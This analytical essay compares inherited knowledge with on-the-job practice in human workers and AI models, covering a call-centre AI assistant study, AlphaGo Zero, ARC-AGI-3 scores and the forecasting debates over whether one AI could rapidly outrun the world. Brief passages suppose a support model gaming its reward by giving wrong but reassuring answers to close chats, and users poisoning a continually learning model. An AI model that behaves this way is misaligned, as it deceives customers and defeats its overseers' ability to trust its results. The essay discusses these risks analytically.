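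In a later American case, the government lost the ability to make Fogbank, a classified material in some nuclear warheads. The plant that made it stopped production around 1989, and when the government needed more, most of the staff had gone and the records were incomplete. According to an article in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* (2009), engineers recreated the old process as well as they could, but the product had problems. They eventually found that the material needed an impurity that had been present in one of the original ingredients and that the modern process removed. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s hadn't known this, so interviewing all of them wouldn't have been enough to recover the process, which depended partly on the supplies.

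Like the famous stranded explorers, these cases aren't a random sample, because people rarely publish articles about technicians who use a manual successfully. The cases show that records can fail badly for new or unusual devices, but not how often they fail in ordinary jobs. A support agent's documentation probably covers her work more fully than a journal article covered laser-building, since thousands of people have used the documentation and complained about the gaps.

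### How much goes with the worker

These tests give different shares for the worker, and we shouldn't expect them to match. In the car plant, hardly any of the reduction in defects depended on the particular people who had achieved it. The surgeons' recent practice also seems to have helped little outside the hospital where they got it. By contrast, about 42% of human capital in Gregory's model depends on the worker's own ability to learn, and in the migration studies, the workers themselves account for around 60% of the income gap between countries.

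The low figures cover a few months' improvement at one site, while the high ones include everything about a person that has developed by adulthood, including what she learned at school. A central estimate of 60% for the contribution of practice is therefore much too high. An estimate near zero is too low for most jobs, because few employers redesign the work around every mistake, as a car plant can.

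Several biases affect where an estimate falls in this range. Measuring performance just after a move overstates the importance of the setting, since the worker may need only a few weeks to adjust. People who choose to move tend to lose little by it, so studying them understates how much the setting matters for a worker picked at random. Studies of wages also pick up bargaining and local prices. A better test would assign experienced agents at random to similar firms with different products, measure the problems they solve rather than their pay, and follow them for a year. It would also need a comparison group of new agents at each firm, because otherwise the year's improvement in software would again look like learning.

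## What AI systems inherit and what they learn by trial and error

If an AI system answered the support centre's customers by itself, it would draw on the same four channels as the human agent, but in very different proportions. Pretraining replaces her schooling and reading, and covers far more text than she could read in a lifetime. Instead of colleagues and a manager, the model has evaluators who rank its answers before release and users who correct it during a chat. Its tools include search engines, databases and the harness, the program that passes information between the model and its task. Its own practice consists of reinforcement learning before release and anything it tries while working.

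What one version of a model learns by practice can also become training data for the next version. It then counts as inherited knowledge, just as a colleague's fix for the payroll screen did for the agent.

### What pretraining leaves out

Pretraining passes on whatever people wrote down and developers collected. In *Training AI will take longer than you think* (Wyclif's Dust, 2025), David Hugh-Jones accepts that this includes some tacit knowledge, since someone who reads an internet forum for long enough gets a feel for its culture, and a model might too. But he expects text to miss much of what people learn through practice, especially in physical work, sales and management. For example, a model trained on the published articles about the TEA laser wouldn't have learned how long to make the electrical leads.

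Pretraining also leaves out what firms keep private. The support firm doesn't publish its chats, so a general model was trained on few examples of how the firm's best agents calm a customer or narrow down a fault. The model also lacks local facts, such as which payroll screen broke on Tuesday.

Local facts are the easiest of these to supply, because somebody can type them into the model's context. Developers need access to the firm's records to pass on its practice. Tacit knowledge may not be in any record, and nobody knows how well it carries over from one job to another. Hugh-Jones asks whether a good lawyer's tacit skills would help a model do a doctor's work, or even whether a Leeds town planner's would help it do the same job in Bristol. He points out that people spend years specialising, and expects AI to master occupations slowly, one at a time.

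### Practice with a clear score

Next-word prediction rewards a model for completing "2 + 2 =" with "4" because people have often written that, while reinforcement learning rewards the same answer because it is correct. Reinforcement learning can therefore help a model find solutions that nobody has written down, as long as there is a way to tell good attempts from bad ones.

DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, had learned partly from records of experts' games. A year later, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which started with the rules and no human games. It learned by playing against itself, beginning with random moves. After three days and about 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

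The removal share of human game records was therefore zero for a program that could play millions of games, although people still supplied the rules, the learning algorithm and the computers. A person playing 1,000 games a year would need 4,900 years to play as many as the program did. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on the differences between brains and neural networks, suggests comparing such a program's games with all the games professionals have ever played. That comparison concerns the historical share of practice, not the share in one player's lifetime.

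People later learned from the programs. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. After programs surpassed people, players made better decisions and more often tried moves that nobody had played before. The researchers graded the moves with a Go program, so a player could score well by memorising the openings that programs often play. That player would still be inheriting knowledge, from a machine that had acquired it by practice.

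Go suits this kind of training because a computer can simulate the game exactly, replay any position and tell who won. Most work lacks these advantages. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel argues that models need both a clear score and the chance to repeat a task many times from the same starting point. A developer can give a thousand copies of a model the same software with the same missing feature and check which copies add it, but can't send a thousand copies through Amazon's online checkout, because Amazon would block them. Building replicas of such sites takes a lot of labour, though Patel expects models to do more of that work as they get better at coding.

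Nobody can build a replica of an election or a new business in the same way. The result may take years, and nobody can rerun the events to find out which decision mattered. Support chats fall in between, because the firm could have a second model play the customer, but the first might then learn to satisfy simulated customers who are easier to please than real ones.

AI developers hope that practice on enough tasks with clear scores will produce skills that also work elsewhere. Patel regards this as an open question.

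### Notes kept during a task

After release, a model can still learn from its attempts by keeping a record of them in its context. This can work after a single failure, and it doesn't damage earlier skills because the weights stay the same. People can usually read and correct the record.

The main limit is how much the context can hold. Patel describes optimists who hope that if a new employee takes six months to become useful, a model could hold six months of experience in its context. Suppose the support agent answers 1,000 chats in that time, and each chat takes up 2,000 tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. The chats alone would take up 2 million tokens, about the largest context that Transformer reported in early 2026. That would leave no room for the documentation or the model's own reasoning.

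Models also tend to do worse as their context gets longer. Patel quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying this can happen when developers train a model on shorter contexts than users give it.

Keeping the notes in a database avoids the problem of space, but the model then has to retrieve the right ones. A note about a change in tax settings might explain why a customer can't log in, yet a search for "login" wouldn't find it.

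### Changing the weights after release

An experienced support agent forgets most of her past chats with customers but gets better at diagnosing faults. Patel thinks that compressing experience in this way helps people apply it to new cases, and that models will need to do the same by updating their weights.

Catastrophic forgetting makes this difficult. A neural network uses many of the same weights for different skills. If a developer trains it on this month's payroll bugs, the weights shift to reduce payroll errors, and nothing in that training stops errors on tax questions from increasing. The brain seems to avoid such forgetting partly by using separate systems. As Transformer explains, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in fairly separate groups of neurons, while the neocortex changes slowly. Some of the evidence Transformer cites suggests that larger language models may forget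 more than smaller ones.

Developers have several partial remedies:

- They can mix old training data with the new, so that errors on old tasks still count. This takes more computation.
- They can freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones, a method called low-rank adaptation. It works for small updates, but not for large changes in skill.
- Google's experimental Titans design gives a frozen model a small memory module, whose own weights change during use whenever something surprising happens.

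Safety is another reason to keep the weights frozen. If every user's feedback changed the model, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and everyone else would get the altered model. A support firm would also need to make sure its model wasn't learning to close chats quickly by giving customers wrong but reassuring answers.

Researchers disagree about whether lasting weight updates are necessary. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, expects that simply scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Patel replies that a model could learn from deployment what an organisation actually does and which mistakes the model tends to make there. He estimates that 30–50% of an AI company's computing power goes to running models for users, which currently teaches the models nothing lasting.

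One could test whether an AI system learns on the job by giving it 1,000 consecutive chats about a product it had never seen. If it learns, it should handle the last hundred better than a fresh copy with the same documentation would. Retesting it on its old tasks would show whether it had forgotten anything. A system's success at a single long task can't show whether it learns or forgets in this way.

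### An assistant trained on the best agents' chats

The support firm introduced its AI assistant mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Only two trainers could teach agents to use it, so members of the same team got access at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each agent's output after she got the assistant with the change among agents who didn't have it yet. Their data cover 5,172 agents, 1,636 of whom they observed using the assistant.

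Agents resolved 1.97 problems an hour before they had the assistant and 0.30 more, or 15%, with it. Most of the gain came from finishing chats sooner and handling more of them at once. The often-quoted figures of 14% overall and 34% for novices come from a 2023 working paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

Agents in their first month solved 0.7 more problems an hour, while those with more than a year's experience showed no measurable gain. Among agents with equal experience, output rose by 36% in the least skilled fifth and didn't change significantly in the most skilled fifth, whose customers became slightly less satisfied.

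Agents who never had the assistant solved about 1.8 problems an hour at first and took eight to ten months to reach 2.5. Those who had it from the start reached 2.5 in two months and passed 3 after five months. This comparison is less reliable than the 15% figure because it compares different people, and the firm seems to have given the assistant to stronger agents. But agents who got the assistant in their fifth month had been improving at the same rate as those who never got it, then improved faster once they had it.

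Several findings suggest that the assistant spread what the best agents did to other agents. Its developer had given the best agents' chats extra weight in training, and weaker agents, who had the most to learn from them, gained the most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that high- and low-skilled agents wrote more similarly with the assistant, scoring 0.61 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 without it. They call this evidence only suggestive, because the topics of the chats may have changed too.

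The assistant also helped more with problems an agent had rarely handled. It shortened chats about her least familiar topics by 15%, compared with 10% for her most familiar ones, after adjusting for how common each topic was overall. We would expect this if the assistant was passing on what other people had learned from practice she lacked. When past chats included too few examples of a problem, it made no suggestion.

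Some of the gain may have come from pretraining, however, rather than from the top agents. The assistant was built on GPT-3, a language model that could already write fluent English before it was trained on any of the firm's chats. This may explain why agents' English improved, particularly in the Philippines.

Technical failures let the researchers check whether agents had learned from the AI assistant or just copied its suggestions. When the assistant stopped working, agents who had used it for only a month were hardly faster than before they got it, but those who had used it for three months handled chats faster. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had usually ignored them. These estimates are noisy, and some imply that agents saved more time during failures than when the assistant was working, presumably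 because the chats were different.

At this firm, inherited knowledge partly replaced practice, much as neighbours' plantings could replace a farmer's own. But the assistant still depends on people practising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that if the best agents rely on suggestions instead of finding their own solutions, later versions will have less to learn from when new problems arise. They found no sign of this during the months they studied.

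### How many examples a person needs

Patel writes that during training, models are a millionth as sample-efficient as people. Any such figure depends heavily on what one counts. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate of 13 trillion for GPT-4. If a person has heard and read 300 million words by adulthood, GPT-3 needed about 1,000 times as much text, and GPT-4 about 43,000 times as much. But GPT-4 used that text to learn law, chemistry and dozens of languages, so its disadvantage on any one subject may be smaller, though it still made mistakes a child would avoid.

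*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* rejects the argument that humans also learn from an enormous amount of data because they are constantly seeing and hearing things. It argues that most of this information is repetitive and predictable, and that people who are blind or deaf often have normal reasoning ability. The essay also notes that in narrow comparisons, such as learning an unknown language from a book, networks seem roughly as good as people at learning from small amounts of data. Why they need so much data in pretraining is still a puzzle.

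Comparisons of this kind can also leave out what a person already knew. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much that knowledge helps. They built a simple game where the player must avoid enemies and spikes, fetch a key and reach a door. They then changed how the game looked or worked, but kept the shortest route the same. Each version had 120 players, who were not told the goal.

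| What the researchers changed | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Climbing a ladder took an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Keys, spikes and other objects looked like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Dangerous objects looked pleasant, and useful ones dangerous | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space was disguised, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
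| Dummy blocks hid the real objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual clues were hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

Players took 11 times as long without the visual clues, so they lost about 91% of their speed. That loss is the removal share of the knowledge behind those clues. Only part of this knowledge is culturally inherited. Players learned from other people that keys open doors, and they lost 58% of their speed when the objects were turned into plain blocks. But babies have some notion of what an object is by two months, so that notion must be inborn or come from their own experience.

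Dubey and colleagues also trained a reinforcement-learning program on a smaller game, because the main one was too hard for it. People finished the smaller game with about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 when its objects and platforms were disguised. The program needed about 4 million for either version. The disguise therefore cut the human advantage from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600. If people had slowed down elevenfold, as they did in the larger game, they would still have had an advantage of a factor of about 120. Earlier knowledge explains much of the gap in this experiment, but probably not all of it. The players still knew how gravity and arrow keys work, which accounts for some of the remaining advantage. But the program's average included only the training runs that succeeded, so its true disadvantage was larger.

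Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another game, people saw a princess, assumed that she was the goal and went straight to her. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards on the way and collected almost four times as much as the people did.

Unlike the 2018 program, which started from nothing, a language model starts with what it learned in pretraining. Patel describes optimists who argue that what matters is how efficiently a model learns within a session, since the developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. If they are right, the relevant comparison for a support centre is between an educated new agent and a pretrained model, both facing an unfamiliar product.

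### Learning games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation designed a test of this kind of learning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, where the player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell and sees what changes. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to make them unlike existing games. Each game has several levels, and in later levels the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

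To set a human baseline, the foundation recruited 486 members of the public. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter with it. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, though a typical person might not solve them all.

The score depends on how many actions the system takes. For each completed level it is

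(human actions / system's actions)²

with a small bonus for beating the human number. If people typically need 10 actions and a system needs 20, it gets 25%, and if it needs 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more. A score of 63% could come from a system that finishes everything with 26% more actions than people need. A system that matches people on the first four levels of a five-level game and fails the last would get 67%.

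When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses older material. At maximum effort on that harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

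OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cites the 99.9% score and calls the test saturated. The 62.7% from the standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it tests them all the same way. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard harness.

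Much of the apparent failure to learn on ARC-AGI-3 was caused by forgetting. The standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, when its reasoning was kept and older material was summarised, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness. Similarly, Astra scored 96.7% on the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to none, far more than it scored on the standard one at maximum effort.

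On the standard harness, Astra kept notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it had developed during play. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then added others to handle guards and moving patrols. This resembles a worker's own practice, which can include making her own tools.

People can also put their own know-how into a harness. Researchers at Duke University built one for Claude Opus 4.6 while they had access to three of the games. It raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The model inherited the researchers' strategy, which helped only in games it suited.

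The foundation tried to keep inherited knowledge out of the games, but the models that play them still bring knowledge from their training. Pretraining data includes descriptions of many games, and developers can generate similar games for their models to practise on. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this may have happened with the foundation's earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code correctly in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the code or named the test. Keeping most of the games private prevents a model from memorising them, but not from practising on similar ones. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% may therefore combine faster learning, better use of notes and more practice before the test.

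*ARC-AGI-3* also says that models' reasoning, unlike people's, is tied to knowledge of the subject. But the players in Dubey and colleagues' study became much worse at a game when they couldn't use what they already knew, which is a reason to doubt that contrast.

A job differs from the games in several ways. ARC Prize stresses that each game has fixed rules and a fixed goal, and that the same action always has the same effect. People spent a median of about seven minutes on an attempt, so nothing in the test takes as long to learn as a firm's products. The notes also last only as long as the game. Astra may have worked out how one set of moving guards behaves, but the test doesn't measure whether it would work out the next set any faster a month later.

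## What forecasters infer from the split

Forecasters disagree about what would happen if an AI system kept everything it learned and went on improving. Some expect it to surpass the rest of the world within weeks, while others expect it to be one more contributor to a very large stock of knowledge. Both sides appeal to the role of inherited knowledge in human success, but their arguments depend on different facts about it. Two people could therefore accept every estimate for hunters and call-centre agents and still make opposite forecasts.

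### Can one learner outrun everyone else?

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in 2008 on a blog they shared, and again on stage in 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky expected what he called "FOOM". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his definition: a local jump in capability, over weeks or hours, to a level where an AI could quickly produce technology that would take people decades. Hanson summarised his case against this in Overcoming Bias' *Debating Yudkowsky*. It goes roughly like this:

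1. Humans came to dominate chimpanzees because they accumulated insights through culture.
2. Culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough of it. A small difference between brains could therefore lead to a huge difference in power.
3. Most of what makes a mind capable is a vast number of specific insights, which many people contribute in small pieces.
4. So one team is unlikely to find a design so good that its AI overtakes the rest of the world in a few weeks.

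Hanson expects superintelligent machines, but he thinks their abilities will come mainly from knowledge and computing power, and only a little from better designs. Fast chips don't change his argument because every competing team can buy them. He also cites Doug Lenat, who built Eurisko, a program Yudkowsky admired. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, since the more one knows, the faster one can learn. But Hanson admits that Lenat's next system, CYC, held a great deal of knowledge and still didn't learn fast.

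François Chollet, who created the Keras software library and later the first ARC test, reached a similar conclusion in a 2017 essay. He wrote that a smart human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape". He argued that an AI with a superhuman brain, living in a human body in the modern world, would probably achieve no more than a smart person does. Otherwise, people with very high IQs would already have extraordinary power over their surroundings. In his view, most of our ability to solve problems is in books, computers and other shared tools, which improve at the pace of a whole civilisation.

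In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that the achievements of clever people show little about what greater intelligence could do, because Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster. Someone who studied only the smartest chimpanzees could similarly have concluded that no ape would ever walk on the Moon. He also considered the evidence from children who grow up without people inconclusive, because human brains evolved with other people around and there was no selection for brains that could develop without them.

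His most direct reply was that an AI could "eat the Internet". Unlike the child in the jungle, it could take in inherited knowledge at once and then add to it. His example of adding to it was AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed human players without learning from any human games. He also mentioned a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players coordinating online, which suggests that many minds don't combine very efficiently.

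The reply about the internet has held up well against Chollet's comparison with the jungle, since language models do start with much of what people have written. It is weaker against Hanson's argument. If every developer can train on the same internet, doing so gives none of them a lead, just as fast chips don't, so a lead has to come from what a system adds.

That makes AlphaGo Zero the more important example, but *Limits to Learning*, an essay based on Henrich's work on culture, disputes what it shows. The essay argues that self-play gave the program practically unlimited data, whereas in most other fields an AI would have to try things in the real world and fail, as people do. It asks readers whether they would rather have an IQ of 200 or immediate access to all the research papers of the next fifty years.

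The essay goes too far in calling the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees "small to none". Herrmann and colleagues found that small children learned far more from a demonstration than chimpanzees did. The ability to absorb culture is a property of an individual brain, and a machine might have much more of it than we do.

Yudkowsky also has a good answer to the general point about data. He agrees that any learner needs some experience, but says it doesn't follow that it needs a lot, or that it needs thirty years rather than three days. The dispute is therefore over how much trial and error a useful advance takes, which probably varies a great deal between fields. In *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, he imagines a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person and gets through a year of thought in 31 seconds. Such a machine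 could do a lot of mathematics in a day, but it would still have to wait two years for the results of a two-year drug trial.

A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* later sided with Hanson on human knowledge, because the most useful systems of the time relied heavily on imitating human experts, though game-playing programs were an exception. The commenter sided with Yudkowsky on reuse, because developers mostly retrained their systems from scratch instead of building on old ones, and thought it reasonable to postpone judgement on most of the other questions.

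The removal share of inherited knowledge is close to 100% for almost any job, but this can't settle the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky because the AI they are arguing about keeps that knowledge. Their disagreement depends on how much a single learner can add once it has all the inherited knowledge. If one system produced more advances than everyone else combined in a field where experiments are slow and expensive, that would be strong evidence against Hanson and Chollet. More victories in games or mathematics would be weaker evidence, since a computer can easily check attempts there.

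### Was the speed of the human ascent a one-off?

Another argument for a sudden jump in AI starts from prehistory. Human brains changed fairly little over the period in which people went from stone tools to rockets, so a small improvement in an AI might also have enormous effects. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that this draws the wrong lesson from evolution:

1. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but almost all of it disappears when they die.
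2. Human culture saved part of each generation's learning for the next, so know-how began to accumulate far faster than genes could change.
3. AI developers already train their models on this accumulated knowledge, and they don't run a process that wastes learning on anything like the scale that evolution did.
4. So the speed of the human ascent is no reason to expect a similar leap in AI.

Pope roughly estimates how much learning evolution failed to pass on. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation, while evolution makes one. Even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, know-how accumulates about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. He sees no untapped gain of that size in AI development. Developers train each new model from scratch, but each uses far more computing power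 than the last, so reusing the old computation wouldn't save much of it.

Matthew Barnett makes a related argument in essays on human and animal intelligence. He calls cultural accumulation a change from zero to one. In his account, a species may go a long time without accumulating culture, but once it starts, even a little, its power soon increases enormously. Accumulating culture slightly faster has no such effect. Barnett therefore expects an AI that is slightly better than people at accumulating culture to join the human economy, like a brilliant professor or an easily copied worker, rather than build a separate civilisation.

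In an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Richard Ngo said he had once found the analogy with human history fairly compelling, but came to think that a sharp cultural shift had caused part of the human jump and wouldn't recur in AI training. Yudkowsky replied that AI would have other advantages. Human brains can't grow or link up at will, whereas a developer might run more and more of an AI.

Barnett's commenters developed this reply by pointing out that people age, sleep, specialise and die, and that each newborn has to start again. Machines need not have these limits, so they may transmit knowledge far better than we do. A developer can copy a trained model in full, so the copy wouldn't have to work through written recipes as later players in the totem-pole experiment did.

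Pope's own numbers are consistent with a large gain. If people pass on only one ten-thousandth of what they learn, a population that passed on everything would have up to 10,000 times as much to build on. The true figure might still be large, but it would be much smaller than 10,000, because most of what a person learns is either useless to others (where she left her keys, for instance) or something they have learned too.

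It also isn't clear that AI has fully taken the step that Pope describes. Models inherit the knowledge people have accumulated, but most of what they work out after release is lost when the session ends. In that respect, a deployed model resembles Pope's animals more than a person with a culture. Patel has suggested that copies of a model could do different jobs and bring what they learn back to a shared model. If that worked, AI would gain a way of accumulating knowledge that humans already have.

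Other commenters questioned the history. Inventions help people make more inventions, so a slow rise in inventiveness could also have led to sudden growth once enough inventions existed. In that case, we couldn't tell from the speed of the ascent whether better copying or better thinking started it. The simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues needed both, with individual learning first. One commenter thought the answer hardly matters, since AI needn't follow the human path either way.

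Pope thinks progress could still be fast if AI systems contribute to AI research or seek out the data that would make them more capable, but he expects either to produce a smaller jump than culture did. His argument seems largely right as a rebuttal of one reason to expect a leap, but it doesn't show that there won't be one.

Forecasters need to know what fraction of one generation's learning reaches the next. They can't get this from estimates of how much of a worker's performance comes from practice or inherited knowledge. The chain experiments come closer to measuring it than wage studies do. Pope's view would look much weaker if a developer let its models pool what they learned at work and progress then sped up severalfold across many fields, and stronger if pooling became routine and the existing trends barely changed.

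### Does copying know-how also copy the ability to create it?

Byrnes, who works at the Astera Institute, agrees that inherited knowledge gives language models much of their power. He draws a different conclusion from it, because he is interested in where that knowledge came from:

1. People created their know-how by open-ended learning, in which each lasting change in someone's understanding made the next idea possible.
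2. A language model mostly learns to imitate what people wrote, and its weights then stay fixed.
3. Imitating what a learner produces doesn't supply the process that changed the learner.
4. So language models will be good at using existing concepts but won't build new fields over the years, as people have done.

Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a developer removes all linear algebra from a model's training text, then puts several linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model couldn't solve hard problems that go beyond the books. The concepts in linear algebra build on one another, so a student must understand matrices before she can multiply them, and be able to multiply them before eigenvectors make sense.

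He thinks the difficulty comes from how a model processes text. For every new token, it passes the input through a fixed series of layers, and within that pass later layers can use what earlier ones worked out, but not the other way round. A model with none of these concepts in its weights has to work them all out again for each token, and it runs out of layers. A human student would take weeks or months to learn them, but by then her brain would have changed and she could read a page that used to be gibberish.

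Critics answer that the model can write down what it works out. The last layer's conclusions then become input for the first layer, so there is no fixed limit on the number of steps. With a long enough context, the notes could serve the same purpose as changed weights. Reinforcement learning could train the model to write explanations it can easily use, and to look for another when one doesn't help.

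Byrnes replies that the notes are only more material to study. He argues that a student's notes help her because she has changed while writing them, and that if she could send them to herself before the course, she would still need weeks to understand them. The critic who pressed him hardest agrees that current models are bad at this kind of learning and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach it. But he thinks it might still be possible to automate AI research, because much of that work needs no deep new concepts.

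Reinforcement learning also weakens the premise that models mostly imitate, because the model also learns from its own attempts. Byrnes accepts this in principle. He thinks human brains get their power from reinforcement learning and planning, and he expects a future type of AI to do the same. If developers keep updating a model's weights after release, he would say that the training program is doing the continual learning and that the model didn't acquire that ability by imitation. His position is consistent, but the distinction makes his claim less useful for forecasting, because a firm that wants its support chats answered won't care which part of the system learns.

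In an early 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the *Doom Debates* podcast, Byrnes withdrew his earlier statement that language models would "plateau". He said that chess engines haven't plateaued either, since they keep getting better at chess. He now says that models will remain weaker than the human brain in certain respects, especially in areas that no person has explored and no company has commissioned data for. He also said that if someone had forced him to guess beforehand, what models can do would probably have surprised him.

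Shapira objected that novelty isn't much of a barrier if a model can program almost anything. Byrnes answered that most new programs resemble something in the training data because so much code is online. He may be right, but a defender of this view could explain away any success by finding something similar on the internet. The linear algebra experiment avoids this problem because the researcher decides in advance what counts as new. Nobody had run it when Byrnes proposed it. If a model extended the missing field on its own, that would be strong evidence against him. GPT-6 Astra's success with unfamiliar ARC games is weaker evidence, because a game that people finish in minutes probably doesn't require many new concepts that build on one another.

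Byrnes's argument relies on the share of practice in the history of a technique, not in one worker's lifetime, so it has little bearing on existing jobs. A model that never invents a concept might still replace a support agent, who can go her whole career without inventing one.

### Will models that don't learn on the job disappoint?

Patel's argument concerns precisely these existing jobs. He set it out in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025):

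1. People are useful at work less because of raw intelligence than because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements.
2. Models don't do this, since they lose most of what they learn about a user or firm when a session ends.
3. So if progress stopped, existing models would replace less than 25% of white-collar employment, even with more training data.
4. Once models can learn on the job, their value will jump, because every copy will be able to use what the others have learned.

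Patel compares the use of written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at her first mistake and writing down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student learns to play this way, however good the notes become. When Patel used language models to edit transcripts and choose clips for his podcast, he rated their work five out of ten, and they didn't improve as his human editors had.

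The tenure studies don't obviously support his first premise. They imply that a worker who never improved would still produce about 61% as much as an experienced colleague in a call centre, 65% in windshield installation and 93% in taxi driving. The gap between new and experienced workers includes what they learn from colleagues, but that doesn't need to be subtracted here, because a model that retains nothing between sessions loses a manager's advice as well as the results of its own attempts. Employers would hardly turn down a very cheap worker who was 61% as productive as an experienced one.

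Patel could reply that these jobs are unusually simple, and that a model may start well below a new employee. Quality also matters more in some jobs than others. If his editor's clips are only 65% as good as they should be, he can't publish them, so they may be worth nothing. In such jobs, a moderate gain in skill can account for nearly all of a worker's value. This makes his argument more plausible for editors and lawyers than for people whose output a firm can add up.

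Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that most useful tasks were held back by something other than models' inability to learn on the job. In mid-2025, models programming on their own did worse than people given three hours, usually because they got confused or acted unwisely. For Patel's transcripts, he thought ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough, but that nobody had yet made this easy to use. By early 2026, Shapira cited estimates that models could manage tasks of up to fourteen hours, though he doubted that the tests were still reliable at that length. Models had therefore overcome some of their other weaknesses without first learning on the job as people do, as Greenblatt would expect. As they overcome more of them, forgetting should more often become the main obstacle.

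Greenblatt also disputes that reinforcement learning is unlike human learning. People notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which is roughly what the algorithm does. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he regards these as differences of degree. He expects developers to compensate by using more data and computing power, and by training a model once and using it many times. He thinks AI will probably automate AI research before it can learn on the job as well as the best people do.

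Another critic suggested that firms could specialise models in layers. A legal AI company could train a model on law in general, then on one country's law, then on the files of a single firm or department. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) answers this kind of proposal with an example. A biologist told Patel that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel agrees, but points out that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently. He adds that every job contains a hundred such tasks, which change from day to day, and that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each task.

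By December 2025, Patel had also changed his forecast, though less than it may seem. In June he had predicted a "huge discontinuity" in the value of models, but he also expected early, flawed versions of continual learning to give plenty of warning. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI video editor would, after six months, understand his preferences as well as a person would. In December he expected gradual progress, with human-level learning on the job perhaps another five to ten years away. He thought the first company to make headway wouldn't dominate the market, because rivals would soon copy it. He also expected the gains from experience to shrink, since the millionth AI consultant would rarely see anything the others had missed.

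The last point fits human learning curves, where most of the gain comes early. It also weakens the idea that an AI would become superintelligent just by doing every job at once, because a million copies that answer similar support chats don't have a million times as much useful experience as one copy.

An *AI 2027* co-author replied to Patel's June essay, largely accepting his argument but expecting continual learning by the end of 2028. He thought AI systems would soon do much of the programming in AI research, which would bring such discoveries sooner. Patel called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that had occupied people for decades. But a system can help design an ability it lacks. AlphaGo's programmers couldn't play Go at its level, and an AI that learned slowly could still run thousands of experiments on learning,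 though it is uncertain whether that would be enough.

Amodei's remark that models trained on short contexts may do worse with long ones is also relevant to this dispute. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026, Patel took it as a sign that skills don't transfer well from short tasks to long ones, let alone from office work to starting a business. Amodei's explanation can also be read more optimistically. If the cause is a mismatch between training and use, developers can train on longer contexts, and what looks like a basic inability to learn may turn out to be a problem of cost and engineering.

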